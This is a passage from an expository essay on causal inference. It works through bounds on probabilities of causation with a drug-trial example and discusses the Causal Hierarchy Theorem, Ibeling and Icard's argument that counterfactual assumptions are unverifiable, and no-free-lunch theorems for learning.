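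If patients keep their rank whatever the dose, Alice would again have been 2.8 points below average and scored 6.9. If the ranks reverse between the two doses, she would have been 2.8 points above average and scored 12.6. A third model, in which scores at the two doses are correlated but not perfectly, gives a spread of possible scores around 8.0. All three models predict the same result for every dose in every trial. De Lara concludes that a model of what would have happened to Alice involves a choice that no experiment can test, and proposes a notation that keeps this choice separate from what experiments can show. The statistician Philip Dawid called such counterfactual claims "metaphysical" in 2000 and wanted causal analysis to do without them. De Lara replies that concepts such as harm and fairness to an individual depend on them.

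### How many patients the drug saves

Although a trial does not fix the share of patients saved, it does not leave it completely open. Suppose that an investigator has run a very large trial of the drug and knows that survival is 25 percent with it and 40 percent without it. The patients whom the drug saves are among those who would live with it, so they make up at most 25 percent of the population. They are also among those who would die without it, a limit of 60 percent that makes no difference here. For a lower limit, note that the share who would live with the drug and the share who would live without it differ by the share saved minus the share killed. The share saved is therefore at least the difference between the survival rates, if that is positive. The bounds are

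- lower: max(0, 0.25 − 0.40) = max(0, −0.15) = 0
- upper: min(0.25, 1 − 0.40) = min(0.25, 0.60) = 0.25

The possibilities range from the drug saving nobody and killing 15 percent of patients to it saving 25 percent and killing 40 percent, which is everyone who would have lived without it. Anything in between is also possible.

Tian and Pearl found that ordinary patient records can narrow the range, even though these records are confounded and would be misleading on their own. The records contain the outcomes of people who chose, or whose physicians chose, one treatment or the other. Subtracting these from the trial results gives the outcomes each group would have had under the treatment it did not get.

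In a population of 10,000, the trial implies that 4,000 would live without the drug. According to the records, 2,270 of them did not take it, so the other 1,730 did. Likewise, 2,500 would live with the drug, and 2,150 of them took it, so the other 350 did not. The investigator can apply the earlier reasoning to each group separately.

| Patients | Number | Would live with the drug | Would live without it | Fewest saved | Most saved |
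|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | 2,900 | 2,150 | 4,000 − 2,270 = 1,730 | 2,150 − 1,730 = 420 | 2,900 − 1,730 = 1,170 |
| Did not take it | 7,100 | 2,500 − 2,150 = 350 | 2,270 | 0 | 350 |
| All | 10,000 | 2,500 | 4,000 | 420 | 1,520 |

A patient is "saved" here if they would live with the drug and die without it, whether or not they actually took it. The share of such patients is between 4.2 and 15.2 percent. The original equations give 7.5 percent.

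Tian and Pearl's general formulas give the same answer. Overall survival in the records is 0.215 + 0.227 = 0.442. The lower bound is the largest of four numbers:

- 0
- survival with the drug minus survival without it: 0.25 − 0.40 = −0.15
- survival in the records minus survival without the drug: 0.442 − 0.40 = 0.042
- survival with the drug minus survival in the records: 0.25 − 0.442 = −0.192

The upper bound is the smallest of another four:

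- survival with the drug: 0.25
- deaths without the drug: 1 − 0.40 = 0.60
- patients who took the drug and lived, plus those who did not and died: 0.215 + 0.483 = 0.698
- survival with the drug minus survival without it, plus patients who took the drug and died and those who did not and lived: 0.25 − 0.40 + 0.075 + 0.227 = 0.152

These bounds are the best possible, because every value from 0.042 to 0.152 belongs to some model that fits both the trial and the records exactly. Tian and Pearl divide the population into eight types, according to whether patients take the drug and whether they would live with it and without it. The shares of the eight types must add up to one, the records supply three more equations, and the trial supplies two. Six equations for eight unknowns leave two shares free, for example the share saved among those who took the drug and the share saved among the rest. A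 computer program then found the largest and smallest values that the equations allow. Tian and Pearl left out the proofs, but *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) credits Li and Pearl with proving the bounds theoretically in 2019.

Combining the trial with the records shows that the drug saves some patients, which the trial alone could not show. The combined data also partly answer the question of the family from the first section, whose relative went without the drug and died. Of the 4,830 patients in that position, the drug would have saved at most 350, or 7.2 percent. (The true figure was 2.2 percent.) The result is less useful for a patient who took the drug and lived. The probability that the drug saved this patient is between 420/2,150 and 1,170/2,150, or 20 and 54 percent, so it could be above or below one half.

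### A lawsuit that the records decide

Sometimes the range narrows to a single value. Tian and Pearl invented a lawsuit over the death of a Mr. A, who chose to take a painkiller. In a trial, 16 of 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 of 1,000 without it, and the manufacturer argues that such a small difference means the drug probably didn't cause his death. Outside the trial, 2 of 1,000 users and 28 of 1,000 non-users died, which seems to help the manufacturer's case even more.

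The trial implies that 28 of the 2,000 people in this population would die if nobody took the drug. In the observational data, 28 non-users died, which accounts for all of these deaths. So none of the users would have died without the drug, and it must have killed both users who died, including Mr. A. The trial alone could not have settled this, because it is compatible with any probability from 0 to 1 that the drug was responsible for his death.

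Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived the numbers, and the conclusion is very sensitive to them. If the death rate without the drug were 14.5 per thousand instead of 14, then 29 people would die without it, one of whom could be a user. We could then conclude only that the probability that the drug killed Mr. A is at least one half, not that it certainly killed him. No real trial of this size could distinguish 14 from 14.5 deaths per thousand. The calculation also assumes that the trial and the records describe the same population, but people who volunteer for trials may differ from the people in the records.

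### The Causal Hierarchy Theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues asked how often the facts at one level determine all the facts at the level above. They say that a level collapses to a lower one in a given model if every model with the same lower-level facts also has the same higher-level facts. Experimental facts never collapse to observational ones, as the model without effects and its rivals show. Counterfactual facts can collapse to experimental ones, but the Causal Hierarchy Theorem states that the models in which any collapse occurs form a set of measure zero.

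Measure generalises length, area and volume. A line drawn across a square has measure zero because it has no area, although it contains infinitely many points. Bareinboim and colleagues apply this idea to causal models with finitely many variables, each taking finitely many values. All the counterfactual facts about such a model fit into a finite list of probabilities, like the shares of Tian and Pearl's eight types. Each list is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has free entries. They prove that the points where levels collapse take up no volume in this space, so the probability of drawing one of them at random from any smooth distribution over the space is zero.

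The proof relies on the kind of swap that turned an inert treatment into one that saves some patients and kills others. In the drug example, some patients who took the drug would have lived either way, and some would have died either way. Suppose we take a few patients from each group, in equal numbers, and swap what would have happened to them without the drug. The records stay the same, because these patients did take the drug, and so do both survival rates in the trial. The only change is that the drug now saves more patients and kills more. With more variables, a swap could easily change the result of some other experiment, so the general proof requires choosing the swapped cases carefully. But it requires little more of the model than some probabilistic relationship between the variables, which almost all models have.

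The problem remains when a system is modeled in less detail. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) proves a version of the theorem for these coarse models. Except in a set of cases of measure zero, a coarse model can match the system on all facts at one level of the causal hierarchy and still be wrong about the level above.

The theorem is easy to overinterpret. It concerns whether a lower level settles every question at a higher one, so experiments can still settle particular counterfactual questions, as in the lawsuit. It also assumes nothing about the model beyond an order in which the variables arise. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that it is not a general impossibility result for causal inference, because an investigator who knows part of the causal structure can often infer effects from observations. Finally, the exceptions can still occur even though they have measure zero. Causal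 models in nature are not drawn from a smooth distribution, and engineers deliberately build systems that belong to the exceptions. Ibeling and Icard's topological version of the theorem replaces measure with a notion of size tied directly to what tests can verify.

### When experiments do settle what would have happened

Suppose that a disease is always fatal when untreated, and that 70 percent of patients survive with treatment. Every treated survivor would have died without the treatment, so the treatment saved all of them. The trial bounds confirm this:

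- lower: max(0, 0.70 − 0) = 0.70
- upper: min(0.70, 1 − 0) = 0.70

The investigator has learned from experimental results alone that the probability of necessity and sufficiency is 0.70. This is possible, even though nobody sees the same patient both treated and untreated, because the outcome without treatment is the same for everyone.

The two trial bounds always differ by the smallest of four numbers: the survival rates with and without the treatment, and the two corresponding death rates. In the drug example these are 25, 40, 75 and 60 percent, so the bounds are 25 percentage points apart. The bounds meet only if one of the four rates is zero, which means that everyone lives or everyone dies under one of the two conditions. If we plot the two survival rates as a point in a square, the bounds meet only on the square's four edges, which have no area.

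Fully deterministic systems are also exceptions. If a lamp is on exactly when its switch is on, experiments with the switch reveal what would have happened had it been in the other position. Ibeling and Icard give an example that involves chance, with an infinite sequence of variables. Each variable after the first is certain to be 1 if any earlier one is 1, and is otherwise decided by a fair coin. As with the fatal disease, one of the two outcomes being compared never varies, so the probabilities of each outcome separately determine their joint probabilities.

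One survivor would refute the hypothesis that a disease is always fatal without treatment, but no number of deaths can verify it, because the true survival rate might be one in a billion. The hypothesis that a coin is exactly fair is unverifiable for the same reason. An investigator doesn't need the exact hypothesis, though. If 300 untreated patients have all died, a survival rate of 1 percent or more is hard to believe, since it would produce such a run less than 5 percent of the time. If survival without treatment is below 1 percent, the share of patients whom the treatment saves can be at most one percentage point lower than the survival rate with treatment. Experiments therefore almost settle the counterfactual question near the edges of the square, and an investigator can verify that a disease is near an edge.

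## The argument that licensing assumptions cannot be verified even in principle

Away from such edges, an investigator who wants an exact answer to a counterfactual question has to add an assumption to the experimental results. Ibeling and Icard argue that no assumption strong enough to license all counterfactual conclusions is verifiable. Their argument has four premises:

1. The best possible data are unlimited samples from every experiment on the variables of interest.
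2. With such data, a hypothesis about the experimental facts is verifiable if and only if it is open.
3. The experimental facts that determine all the counterfactual facts form a meagre set.
4. A meagre set contains no open set except the empty one.

If an assumption were both verifiable and strong enough to license every counterfactual conclusion, it would correspond to an open set contained in a meagre set. The only such set is the empty set, so the assumption would be false in every possible model.

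### Samples from every experiment

If the drug and survival are the only variables, an experimenter can set each of them to 0, set it to 1 or leave it alone, which makes nine experiments, counting the one that leaves both alone. Some of these are only hypothetical, since nobody can set a patient's survival to 1. With three variables there are 27. Ibeling and Icard imagine a learner who runs all of the experiments at every step and gets one new result from each. No laboratory could do this, but imagining such a learner strengthens the argument, because real investigators can't verify anything that this learner can't.

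The results come from different individuals, so even this learner never sees how one person would have fared in two experiments.

Ibeling and Icard extend the openness theorem from ordinary samples to experiments by treating all the results from one step as a single large observation. Because these results are independent, the distribution of this observation is the product of the distributions in the separate experiments. Such products converge weakly exactly when each of the separate distributions does, so the original theorem applies. A hypothesis is open if, whenever it is true, knowing finitely many experimental probabilities to within some margin of error would be enough to guarantee it. For example, the hypothesis that a drug lowers the survival rate is open, but the hypothesis that it leaves the rate exactly the same is not.

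One could also define closeness between counterfactual distributions. By that standard, "the drug harms more than 1 percent of patients" would be open too. But Ibeling and Icard find it unclear what empirical content a theorem about these open sets would have, and nobody knows how to draw samples from counterfactual distributions in general.

### Room for a different answer

A set is nowhere dense if every non-empty open set contains a non-empty open subset that has no points in common with it. A line in a plane is nowhere dense because any disc it crosses contains a smaller disc it does not touch. A meagre set is a countable union of nowhere dense sets. The rational numbers are meagre because there are countably many of them and each one forms a nowhere dense set, even though they come arbitrarily close to every real number.

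Experiments and records give limited information about the 7,100 patients who went without the drug. The records show how many of them lived and, combined with a trial, how many would have lived with the drug. These numbers are the totals of a table whose four inner cells are unknown: how many patients would have lived either way, died either way, lived only with the drug, or lived only without it.

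| Untreated patients | Would die with the drug | Would live with the drug | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died without it | ? | ? | 4,830 |
| Lived without it | ? | ? | 2,270 |
| Total | 6,750 | 350 | 7,100 |

If none of the four outer totals is zero, the inner cells can always change without affecting those totals. At least one diagonal of the table must have patients in both of its cells, because if each diagonal had an empty cell, those two cells would share a row or column, whose total would be zero. We can then move the same small number of patients from each cell on the occupied diagonal into each cell on the other, and every total stays the same.

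According to the original equations, 245 of these untreated patients would live either way, 4,725 would die either way, 105 would be saved by the drug and 2,025 would be killed by it. Suppose we move 100 patients from each of the first two groups into the last two, so that the drug would save 205 and kill 2,125. The probability of necessity and sufficiency in the whole population then rises from 7.5 to 8.5 percent, but the records and the trial results don't change.

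Ibeling and Icard express the condition that no total is zero as two strict inequalities. For the drug example they are

- 0 < P(Y_1 = 0) − P(X = 1, Y = 0) < P(X = 0)
- 0 < P(X = 0, Y = 0) < P(X = 0)

The middle term of the first line, 0.75 − 0.075 = 0.675, is the share of the population who went without the drug and would have died if they had taken it. The middle term of the second, 0.483, is the share who went without the drug and died. Both are between 0 and 0.71, the share who went without the drug.

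The inequalities hold in every model if "less than" is replaced with "at most", because part of a group cannot be smaller than zero or larger than the whole group. An exception must therefore satisfy at least one exact equation, such as "nobody who went without the drug died". Arbitrarily small changes in the probabilities break such an equation, just as they break the hypothesis that a coin is exactly fair, so the exceptions are nowhere dense.

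A system with more variables allows more experiments, and one of them could detect an exchange that changes only some of the variables. Suppose the investigator also records blood clots, which the drug can cause and which can kill. If two patients exchanged their survival outcomes under the drug but kept their clots, an experiment that recorded both would reveal the change. Ibeling and Icard therefore exchange the whole response to X = 1, where X is the first variable in the time order, including the values of all later variables under any further intervention. They make the exchange between small, equally large parts of two groups. In both groups, X would be 0 if nobody intervened, and the two groups have opposite outcomes for Y whichever value X takes.

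Every experiment that sets X to 1 then gives the same results as before, because the two parts have changed places. In every other experiment X is 0 for these individuals, and their original equations still apply. X has to come first because an intervention on an earlier variable that affects X might switch X to 1 in some of these individuals and reveal the exchange. When the records in the drug example include blood pressure, hypertension comes first, and both inequalities also hold for its effect on survival.

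The new model has the same time order as the old one, so knowing which variables come first does not help an investigator tell the two apart. Asking patients which treatment they would choose, and then assigning one by coin flip, samples some counterfactual quantities directly. That would not help either, because the exchange takes place among people who would have made the same choice and leaves the results for that group unchanged.

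The published version of the proof had a gap in the step from two variables to many. Each complete set of experimental facts includes the facts about X and Y alone, and the proof has to show that if the exceptional cases for X and Y are negligible, so are the complete sets that contain them. The argument in the 2021 supplement relied on the map from the complete facts to those about X and Y being continuous. That is not enough, because a continuous function can map a whole interval to a single value, and a single value is nowhere dense but an interval is not. Saminul Haque pointed out the gap, and Ibeling and Icard corrected the proof in 2022, without changing the theorem, by arguing that the map also sends open sets to open sets, which rules out such intervals.

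The last premise is the Baire category theorem, a standard result that holds in the spaces used here. The argument needs it only for systems with infinitely many variables. If a system has finitely many variables, only finitely many could come first, so the exceptions form a finite union of nowhere dense sets. Such a union is itself nowhere dense, so by definition it contains no non-empty open set.

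### Assumptions about individuals

The theorems concern sets of experimental facts, but "the drug never harms anyone" is not a claim about the result of any experiment. It is true in some models and false in others that give exactly the same experimental results. Ibeling and Icard state their corollary for causal hypotheses in general and do not prove this case separately, though doing so takes only a short extra step.

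Suppose that an assumption is verifiable and licenses all counterfactual conclusions, and take any model in which it is true.

- A test has the same chance of accepting the assumption in every data-equivalent model, so a verifiable assumption must be true in all of them.
- Because the assumption licenses all counterfactual conclusions, data-equivalent models in which it is true agree on every counterfactual fact.
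- So all models with these experimental facts agree on every counterfactual fact, which means that the experimental facts belong to the meagre set.

The same reasoning applies to every model in which the assumption is true. Because the assumption is verifiable, the experimental facts of all these models together form an open set. This open set lies inside the meagre set, so it is empty, and no model satisfies the assumption.

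The assumption that the drug never harms anyone would be enough to answer every counterfactual question about the drug and survival. Tian and Pearl's eight types of patient include two whom the drug would kill, one among those who take it and one among those who do not. Ruling these out leaves six unknown shares, which can be calculated from the six equations that the records and the trial supply.

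Experimental results can almost never verify that a drug harms nobody. If a drug is harmless, the table of untreated patients has an empty cell for those who lived without it but would have died with it. If no row or column total is zero, some patients must live either way and others must die either way. Replacing one patient of each kind with one whom the drug would save and one whom it would kill leaves every total unchanged. A harmful drug could therefore produce the same experimental results.

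The exceptions are drugs for which the results rule out harm, for instance because everyone who takes them lives. No trial can verify that exactly, but a large one can verify that nearly everyone who takes the drug lives. The share of people the drug kills must then be small, because it cannot exceed the share who would die if everyone took it.

### Two meanings of "negligible"

A set can be negligible in one topology and not in another. If every set were open, for example, only the empty set would be meagre. But the argument requires a topology whose open sets are the verifiable hypotheses. For finitely many yes-or-no variables, this is just the ordinary notion of closeness between finite lists of probabilities. The choice is more disputable for continuous measurements, where Boeken and colleagues trace the role of the weak topology to a requirement on the tests themselves, that their results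 must not change under small measurement errors.

Measure gives a different account of what is negligible, and the two can disagree completely. Remove the middle quarter of the interval from 0 to 1, then a stretch of length 1/16 from the middle of each remaining piece, then 1/64 from the middle of each of the four pieces left, and so on. The removed stretches have a total length of

1/4 + 2/16 + 4/64 + … = 1/2

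The points that remain have length one half, yet they are nowhere dense and so contain no interval. If someone picked a coin's bias at random between 0 and 1, it would have an even chance of being one of these points, but no test could verify that it was. There are also sets of length zero whose complements are meagre.

For causal models with finitely many variables, the theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues that collapse has measure zero would already be enough to show that collapse is unverifiable, because every non-empty open set of models has positive volume. The topological proof extends this result to systems with infinitely many variables, such as a process that runs indefinitely, where volume has no obvious counterpart. It also answers the objection that "measure zero" depends on which measure one picks.

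Investigators sometimes defend an assumption on the grounds that it excludes only a negligible set of models. *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (2024) defends faithfulness, an assumption used to infer causal structure from observations, in this way. It shows that the networks that satisfy faithfulness form an open and dense set, so the exceptions are nowhere dense. An assumption that licenses all counterfactual conclusions cannot be defended this way, because infinitely many counterfactual distributions are compatible with each ordinary set of experimental results, and the assumption has to exclude all but one of them.

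### All counterfactual conclusions, or only some

Few investigators need to answer every counterfactual question, and some questions can be answered with no licensing assumption except that the trial and the records describe the same population. One such question is how the patients who did not take the drug would have fared with it.

In the example from Bareinboim and colleagues, 25 percent of the population live if everyone takes the drug. Patients who take it without being told to, and live, make up 21.5 percent. The other 3.5 percent must be people who would otherwise have gone without. As 71 percent of the population go without, the share of them who would have lived with the drug is

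(0.25 − 0.215) / 0.71 = 0.035 / 0.71 ≈ 0.05

About 5 percent of the untreated patients would have lived with the drug, compared with the 32 percent who lived without it. The same calculation for the treated patients gives (0.40 − 0.227) / 0.29, so about 60 percent of them would have lived without the drug, compared with the 74 percent who lived with it. An investigator can therefore conclude, without knowing the underlying equations, that the physicians gave the drug to a group that it helped on average and withheld it from a group that it would have greatly harmed.

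This works because there are only two treatments. If patients chose among three drugs, a trial of the first would show how users of the other two, as a single group, would have fared on it, but not how users of the second drug in particular would have fared.

The proof of the corollary also covers assumptions that license only some conclusions. Otherwise, the corollary would have little bearing on practice. Ibeling and Icard consider six probabilities of causation, each of which relates two outcomes of the same individual. The six include the probability of necessity and sufficiency, the probability of necessity (the chance that a patient who took the drug and lived would have died without it), and the probability of sufficiency (the chance that a patient who went without it and died would have lived with it). If the treatment comes first in the time order, an exchange among the untreated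 patients changes four of the six, and an exchange among the treated patients changes the other two. So an assumption that licensed even one of these quantities would be unverifiable.

The amount of freedom can be large. In the drug example, Tian and Pearl's bounds on the share saved are 11 percentage points apart.

An investigator can verify that such a gap exists. "None of the totals is zero" is a strict inequality and therefore open, so if it is true, enough data will show, with a bounded chance of error, that the experiments do not determine the answer to the counterfactual question. No amount of data can verify the opposite claim, that the experiments determine the answer exactly.

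More measurements may narrow the gap. Suppose a laboratory develops a test for natural resistance and gives it to every patient before treatment. A trial then finds that all resistant patients survive with the drug and 70 percent survive without it, while all other patients die with the drug. Because the outcome with the drug is certain in each group, the drug saves exactly 30 percent of resistant patients, or 7.5 percent of the population, and nobody else. The investigator cannot verify that the two survival rates are exactly 100 percent and zero, but verifying that they are within a tenth of a percentage point of those values would determine the share saved to within a tenth of a point. Whether such a measurement exists depends on the biology of the disease, and for many diseases nobody has found one.

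### Background knowledge

In practice, investigators know some pharmacology, which rules out some of the conceivable models. A hypothesis that is unverifiable among all models may be verifiable among those that remain, just as we can decide whether a coin is fair once we rule out the other biases close to 0.5. So the corollary, as literally stated, may not apply to an investigator with background knowledge.

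However, the background knowledge must then itself be unverifiable. Call it K. Suppose that anyone who takes K for granted can verify a further hypothesis H, and that K and H together license all counterfactual conclusions. If K were verifiable, we could test both and accept "K and H" only when both pass. We would rarely accept it wrongly, because K would rarely pass if it were false, and H would rarely pass if it were false and K were true. "K and H" would therefore be verifiable, which the corollary rules out.

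K may still be justified. A pharmacologist may believe that a drug cannot harm patients because it acts only on a bacterium that human bodies do not need. Evidence for this belief would come from other studies, of bacteria and human tissue, and perhaps from the success of similar reasoning about other drugs. We could add the variables from those studies to the model, but the theorem would then apply to the larger model. At some point the pharmacologist has to rely on something besides statistical tests, such as the simplicity of an explanation or the similarity of one system to another. Ibeling and Icard accept that expert knowledge sometimes justifies causal assumptions, but their result concerns what we can establish from data alone.

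The kind of background knowledge also matters. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) divides the constraints that make counterfactual quantities identifiable into graphical ones, about which variables affect which, and functional ones, about the form of the equations. The graph alone is usually not enough to identify the share of patients whom a drug saves. Suppose an investigator knows that another drug affects survival and that the two have no common cause. If 40 percent of patients live with this drug and 25 percent without it, the share saved can still be anywhere between 15 and 40 percent. A restriction on how individuals respond can reduce this range to a single value. For example, if the drug harms nobody, it saves exactly 15 percent.

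### The systems covered by the theorem

Ibeling and Icard prove their results for variables with two values each, and note that the results generalise to any countable number of values. They assume that no variable affects itself through a chain of others, and that each has only finitely many direct causes among the recorded variables. If there are infinitely many variables, they also assume that no complete outcome has a positive probability. An endless series of fair coin tosses meets this condition, because every particular sequence has probability zero, but an endless deterministic process does not.

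The theorem therefore does not cover systems with feedback, such as prices and demand that affect each other, though Ibeling and Icard expect a similar theorem to hold for them. They also reported that they had begun work on continuous variables. With such variables, models can still agree on every trial and disagree about an individual, as three models did in De Lara's example of Alice's health score. The openness criterion of Boeken and colleagues already applies to continuous measurements. The remaining task would be to prove that the exceptions are meagre when there is a separate experiment for each of infinitely many possible doses.

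### Weaker standards of success

The corollary's definition of verifiability requires a bound on the chance of error at every sample size, which may be too strict. Scientists accept many theories without being able to bound the chance that they are wrong, and may be content with methods that eventually reach the truth.

In *Open Problem*, Lin (2025) ranks four standards for methods of learning from data. The two strictest are uniform and pointwise consistency. The third is convergence to the truth in almost all cases (all but a nowhere dense set) with some robustness to small changes, and the weakest is the same convergence without the robustness. Lin recommends aiming for the highest standard a problem allows. Lin and Jiji Zhang proved in 2020 that, for causal networks with categorical variables, a method can meet the third standard without ruling out any network in advance, but it must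 then fail in some cases where the true network is relatively complex.

Some licensing assumptions are unverifiable because verification requires bounded error, so relaxing that requirement helps. For example, "This disease is always fatal without treatment" is a claim about experimental facts, and it licenses conclusions about how many patients the treatment saves. It cannot be verified, but an investigator who accepts it until an untreated patient survives will converge to the truth whether or not it is true.

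"The drug never harms anyone" likewise gains nothing. Almost every model in which it is true has a counterpart that implies the same data but in which it is false, and no method can tell the two apart even with unlimited data. Nor can any method meet even the weakest of the four standards when the question is what share of patients a drug saves. That standard lets a method fail on a nowhere dense set of cases, so the method would still have to succeed throughout some open set of counterfactual distributions. Such a set always contains two distributions that differ only by a very small exchange of patients. These give the same experimental results but different shares saved, so the method must be wrong about at least one of them.

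A method can still avoid error by declining to answer. Bhadane and colleagues propose tests that return yes, no or "unidentifiable". One of their examples is testing, using only observational records, whether survival would reach some threshold if everyone took a treatment. In the drug example, the records imply that between 21.5 and 92.5 percent of people would survive if everyone took the drug. With enough records, the test will therefore return yes for a threshold of 20 percent, no for 95 percent and "unidentifiable" for 50 percent.

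We can use trial results to treat the question of harm in the same way. If survival is lower with a drug than without it, we can use a test to conclude, with a bounded chance of error, that the drug harms some patients. Otherwise the correct verdict is almost always "unidentifiable". The verdict that the drug harms nobody would be correct only if everyone would survive with it or everyone would die without it. Neither condition can be verified, so no test can establish that verdict with a bounded chance of error.

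## How this compares with no-free-lunch theorems for learning

Ibeling and Icard compare their result with the no-free-lunch theorems of machine learning, which show that no method of learning from examples works well in every situation. In both causal inference and prediction, an investigator who assumes nothing has no guarantee of getting close to the right answer from the data at hand. As examples accumulate, a prediction method that assumes very little can still approach the best possible performance, but many causal questions remain unanswered however much data there are.

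### All learners are equal on average

In these theorems, a learner is any rule that turns a set of labelled examples into predictions about new cases. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) give a small example in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*. On each of three mornings, someone predicts whether their oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it tasted on earlier mornings. There are eight possible sequences of outcomes. Any rule the person follows gets all three predictions right in one sequence, two right in three sequences, one right in three sequences and none right in one sequence. So, averaged over the eight sequences, expecting tomorrow's oatmeal to taste like today's works no better than expecting the opposite.

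David Wolpert published the general theorem in 1996. Suppose that there are finitely or countably many possible cases, that each has a label of 0 or 1, and that new cases come independently from any fixed distribution. Each case x has its own probability p_x of having the label 1. If we average over all the p_x, giving every value between 0 and 1 equal weight, then for every learner and every sample size that leaves some cases unseen,

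expected error on cases outside the sample = 1/2

This averaging makes an unseen case as likely to be a 0 as a 1, whatever the labels in the sample, so every prediction about it has an even chance of being wrong.

Wolpert concluded that all learners are equivalent on average. On his interpretation, cross-validation, which chooses the learner that predicts best on data not used to train them, has no more formal justification than "anti-cross-validation", which chooses the one that predicts worst. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept the mathematics but reject this interpretation, because averaging in this way amounts to assuming that past cases carry no information about new ones. Wolpert thought that anyone who relies on a learner must first show that past cases do carry such information, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert must justify the average.

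This objection does not affect Ibeling and Icard's result, which involves no average over causal models.

### A learnable target that defeats a given learner

Another no-free-lunch theorem needs no average in its conclusion. It comes from a textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, and Hirata (2026), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, gives a computer-checked proof. Take any learner that predicts yes-or-no labels, and any sample size m that is less than half the number of possible cases. There is then a distribution of labelled cases for which

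- some prediction rule has an error of zero, and
- with probability at least 1/7, the learner's own rule has an error above 1/8 after m examples.

A rule's error here is its chance of being wrong about a new case drawn from the same distribution, whether or not that case also appeared in the sample. The first condition means the target is learnable, since a learner that always guessed the perfect rule would succeed.

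Suppose that a hospital sorts patients into 20 equally common types, and that all patients of the same type have the same outcome. There are 2²⁰ ways, just over a million, of assigning an outcome to each type. The learner gets the records of 10 patients. They belong to at most 10 types, so the records contain nothing about at least 10 others. For each missing type, the learner's prediction is wrong under exactly half of the assignments that fit the records. Averaged over all assignments, the learner's error is therefore at least

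(10/20) × (1/2) = 1/4

On at least one assignment, this learner's expected error must be no lower than the average, and so at least 1/4. The constants in the theorem follow because, if the error exceeds 1/8 with probability q, the expected error is at most q + (1 − q)/8, which reaches 1/4 only if q is at least 1/7. Hirata's statement requires more than 2m possible cases, but the argument uses only 2m, so 20 types are enough for 10 examples.

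These constants are very conservative. An error above 1/8 means being wrong about at least three of the 20 types. If coin tosses decided the outcomes of ten missing types, the learner would be wrong about two or fewer of them with probability 56/1,024, or about 5 percent. So for some assignment of outcomes, the learner is wrong about three or more types at least 94 percent of the time.

However, the bad assignment depends on the sample size. After 100 records from the same hospital, only about 0.6 percent of patients, on average, belong to a type that is missing from the records. A learner that memorizes the outcome for each type will be right about nearly every patient, whichever assignment is true. The theorem applies to 100 examples only if there are at least 200 types.

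### Learners that approach the best possible error

With infinitely many types, no finite sample includes them all. The error of the learner that remembers outcomes still approaches zero under every assignment, because each type eventually appears, but this may take a very long time. Suppose that the share of patients outside the n most common types is 1/(2 + log₁₀ n). A sample of n patients contains at most n types, so the missing types make up at least 1/8 of patients after a million records and at least 1/14 after a trillion. If a coin toss had decided each type's outcome, every learner would on average be wrong about at least 6 percent of patients after a million records and 3.5 percent after a trillion. By spreading patients more thinly over the types, we can make this decline as slow as we like.

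Remembering outcomes does not work for continuous measurements, because a new patient may not exactly match anyone in the records. The nearest-neighbour method instead finds the k most similar patients in the records and predicts the outcome that most of them had. Charles Stone proved in 1977 that if k grows with the number of records but makes up a vanishing share of them, the method's expected error approaches the lowest possible error for every distribution of finitely many numerical measurements and an outcome. A learner with this property is called universally consistent. The lowest possible error is that of someone who knows the true distribution. It is often above zero, since even that person will be wrong about 30 percent of patients in a group where 70 percent survive.

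*No free lunch theorems*, from the French computer science laboratory LORIA, points out that the theorems for finite samples apply even to consistent learners. Such a learner does well on any distribution once the sample is large enough, but the size required depends on the distribution, so at every sample size there is some distribution on which it does badly. Without further assumptions, an investigator cannot know how large the sample must be.

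### What unlimited data leave open

Causal inference has no equivalent of Stone's theorem. In the drug example, a universally consistent learner with enough patient records would predict survival as well as anyone could, as long as physicians kept prescribing as before. But the official wanted to know how many patients would survive if everyone took the drug. A model in which 25 percent would survive fits the records as well as the model without effects, in which 44.2 percent would survive.

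The true answers are 19.2 points apart, so any method that estimates this number from the records must have an expected error of at least 9.6 points in one of the two models. Adding more records doesn't lower this bound. Across all models that fit the records, the answers range from 21.5 to 92.5 percent, so the worst-case error is at least 35.5 points.

The official could resolve the matter with a trial. But even a perfect trial combined with perfect records can only place the share of patients whom the drug saves between 4.2 and 15.2 percent. Any estimate of that share therefore has a worst-case error of at least 5.5 points, and further experiments on the same variables would not lower that minimum.

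Without assumptions, an investigator loses guarantees about prediction at finite sample sizes, but may be unable to answer a causal question even with unlimited data. Mistakes in causal inference may also never be discovered. A hospital that predicts a patient's survival will find out whether the prediction was right, but it will never find out whether a treated survivor would have died without the treatment.

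Prediction runs into a similar problem when some kinds of cases never appear in the data. If all the records are of patients under 60, adding more of them won't show how older patients fare. Stone's theorem doesn't apply here, because it assumes that new patients come from the same distribution as the old ones. A patient's outcome under the treatment they did not get is also missing from the data, but while the hospital could start recording older patients, nobody can record both outcomes for the same patient.

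### Belot's stronger conclusion

*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) reaches a much bleaker conclusion about prediction. A learner sees more and more of an infinite sequence of zeros and ones, and either predicts the next digit or gives a probability for it. Belot proves that in several versions of this problem, every method fails incomparably more often than it succeeds.

In the simplest version, success means making only finitely many mistakes. After its last mistake, a deterministic method predicts every digit correctly, so the digits up to that point determine all the rest. There are only countably many finite beginnings, so the method succeeds on at most countably many sequences and fails on uncountably many. In other versions, the comparison is topological, and the method succeeds only on a meagre set of sequences.

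Belot also shows that no method dominates all the others. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain, every computable method has a better rival and an "evil twin" that succeeds only where the original fails. If success means making finitely many mistakes, the twin can predict the opposite digit each time. The better rival starts by predicting the sequence that contradicts every prediction of the original method. It continues as long as the data match that sequence, and otherwise predicts what the original would. It therefore succeeds wherever the original does and on one more sequence. So learners in this setting are not all equivalent, contrary to Wolpert's slogan, but none is best.

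Failure can be common even though nearest neighbours succeed for every distribution, partly because success means different things in the two results. When someone tosses a fair coin forever, a learner that guesses each toss has the lowest possible error rate, one half, so it succeeds by Stone's standard. But with probability one it makes infinitely many mistakes, as does every other method.

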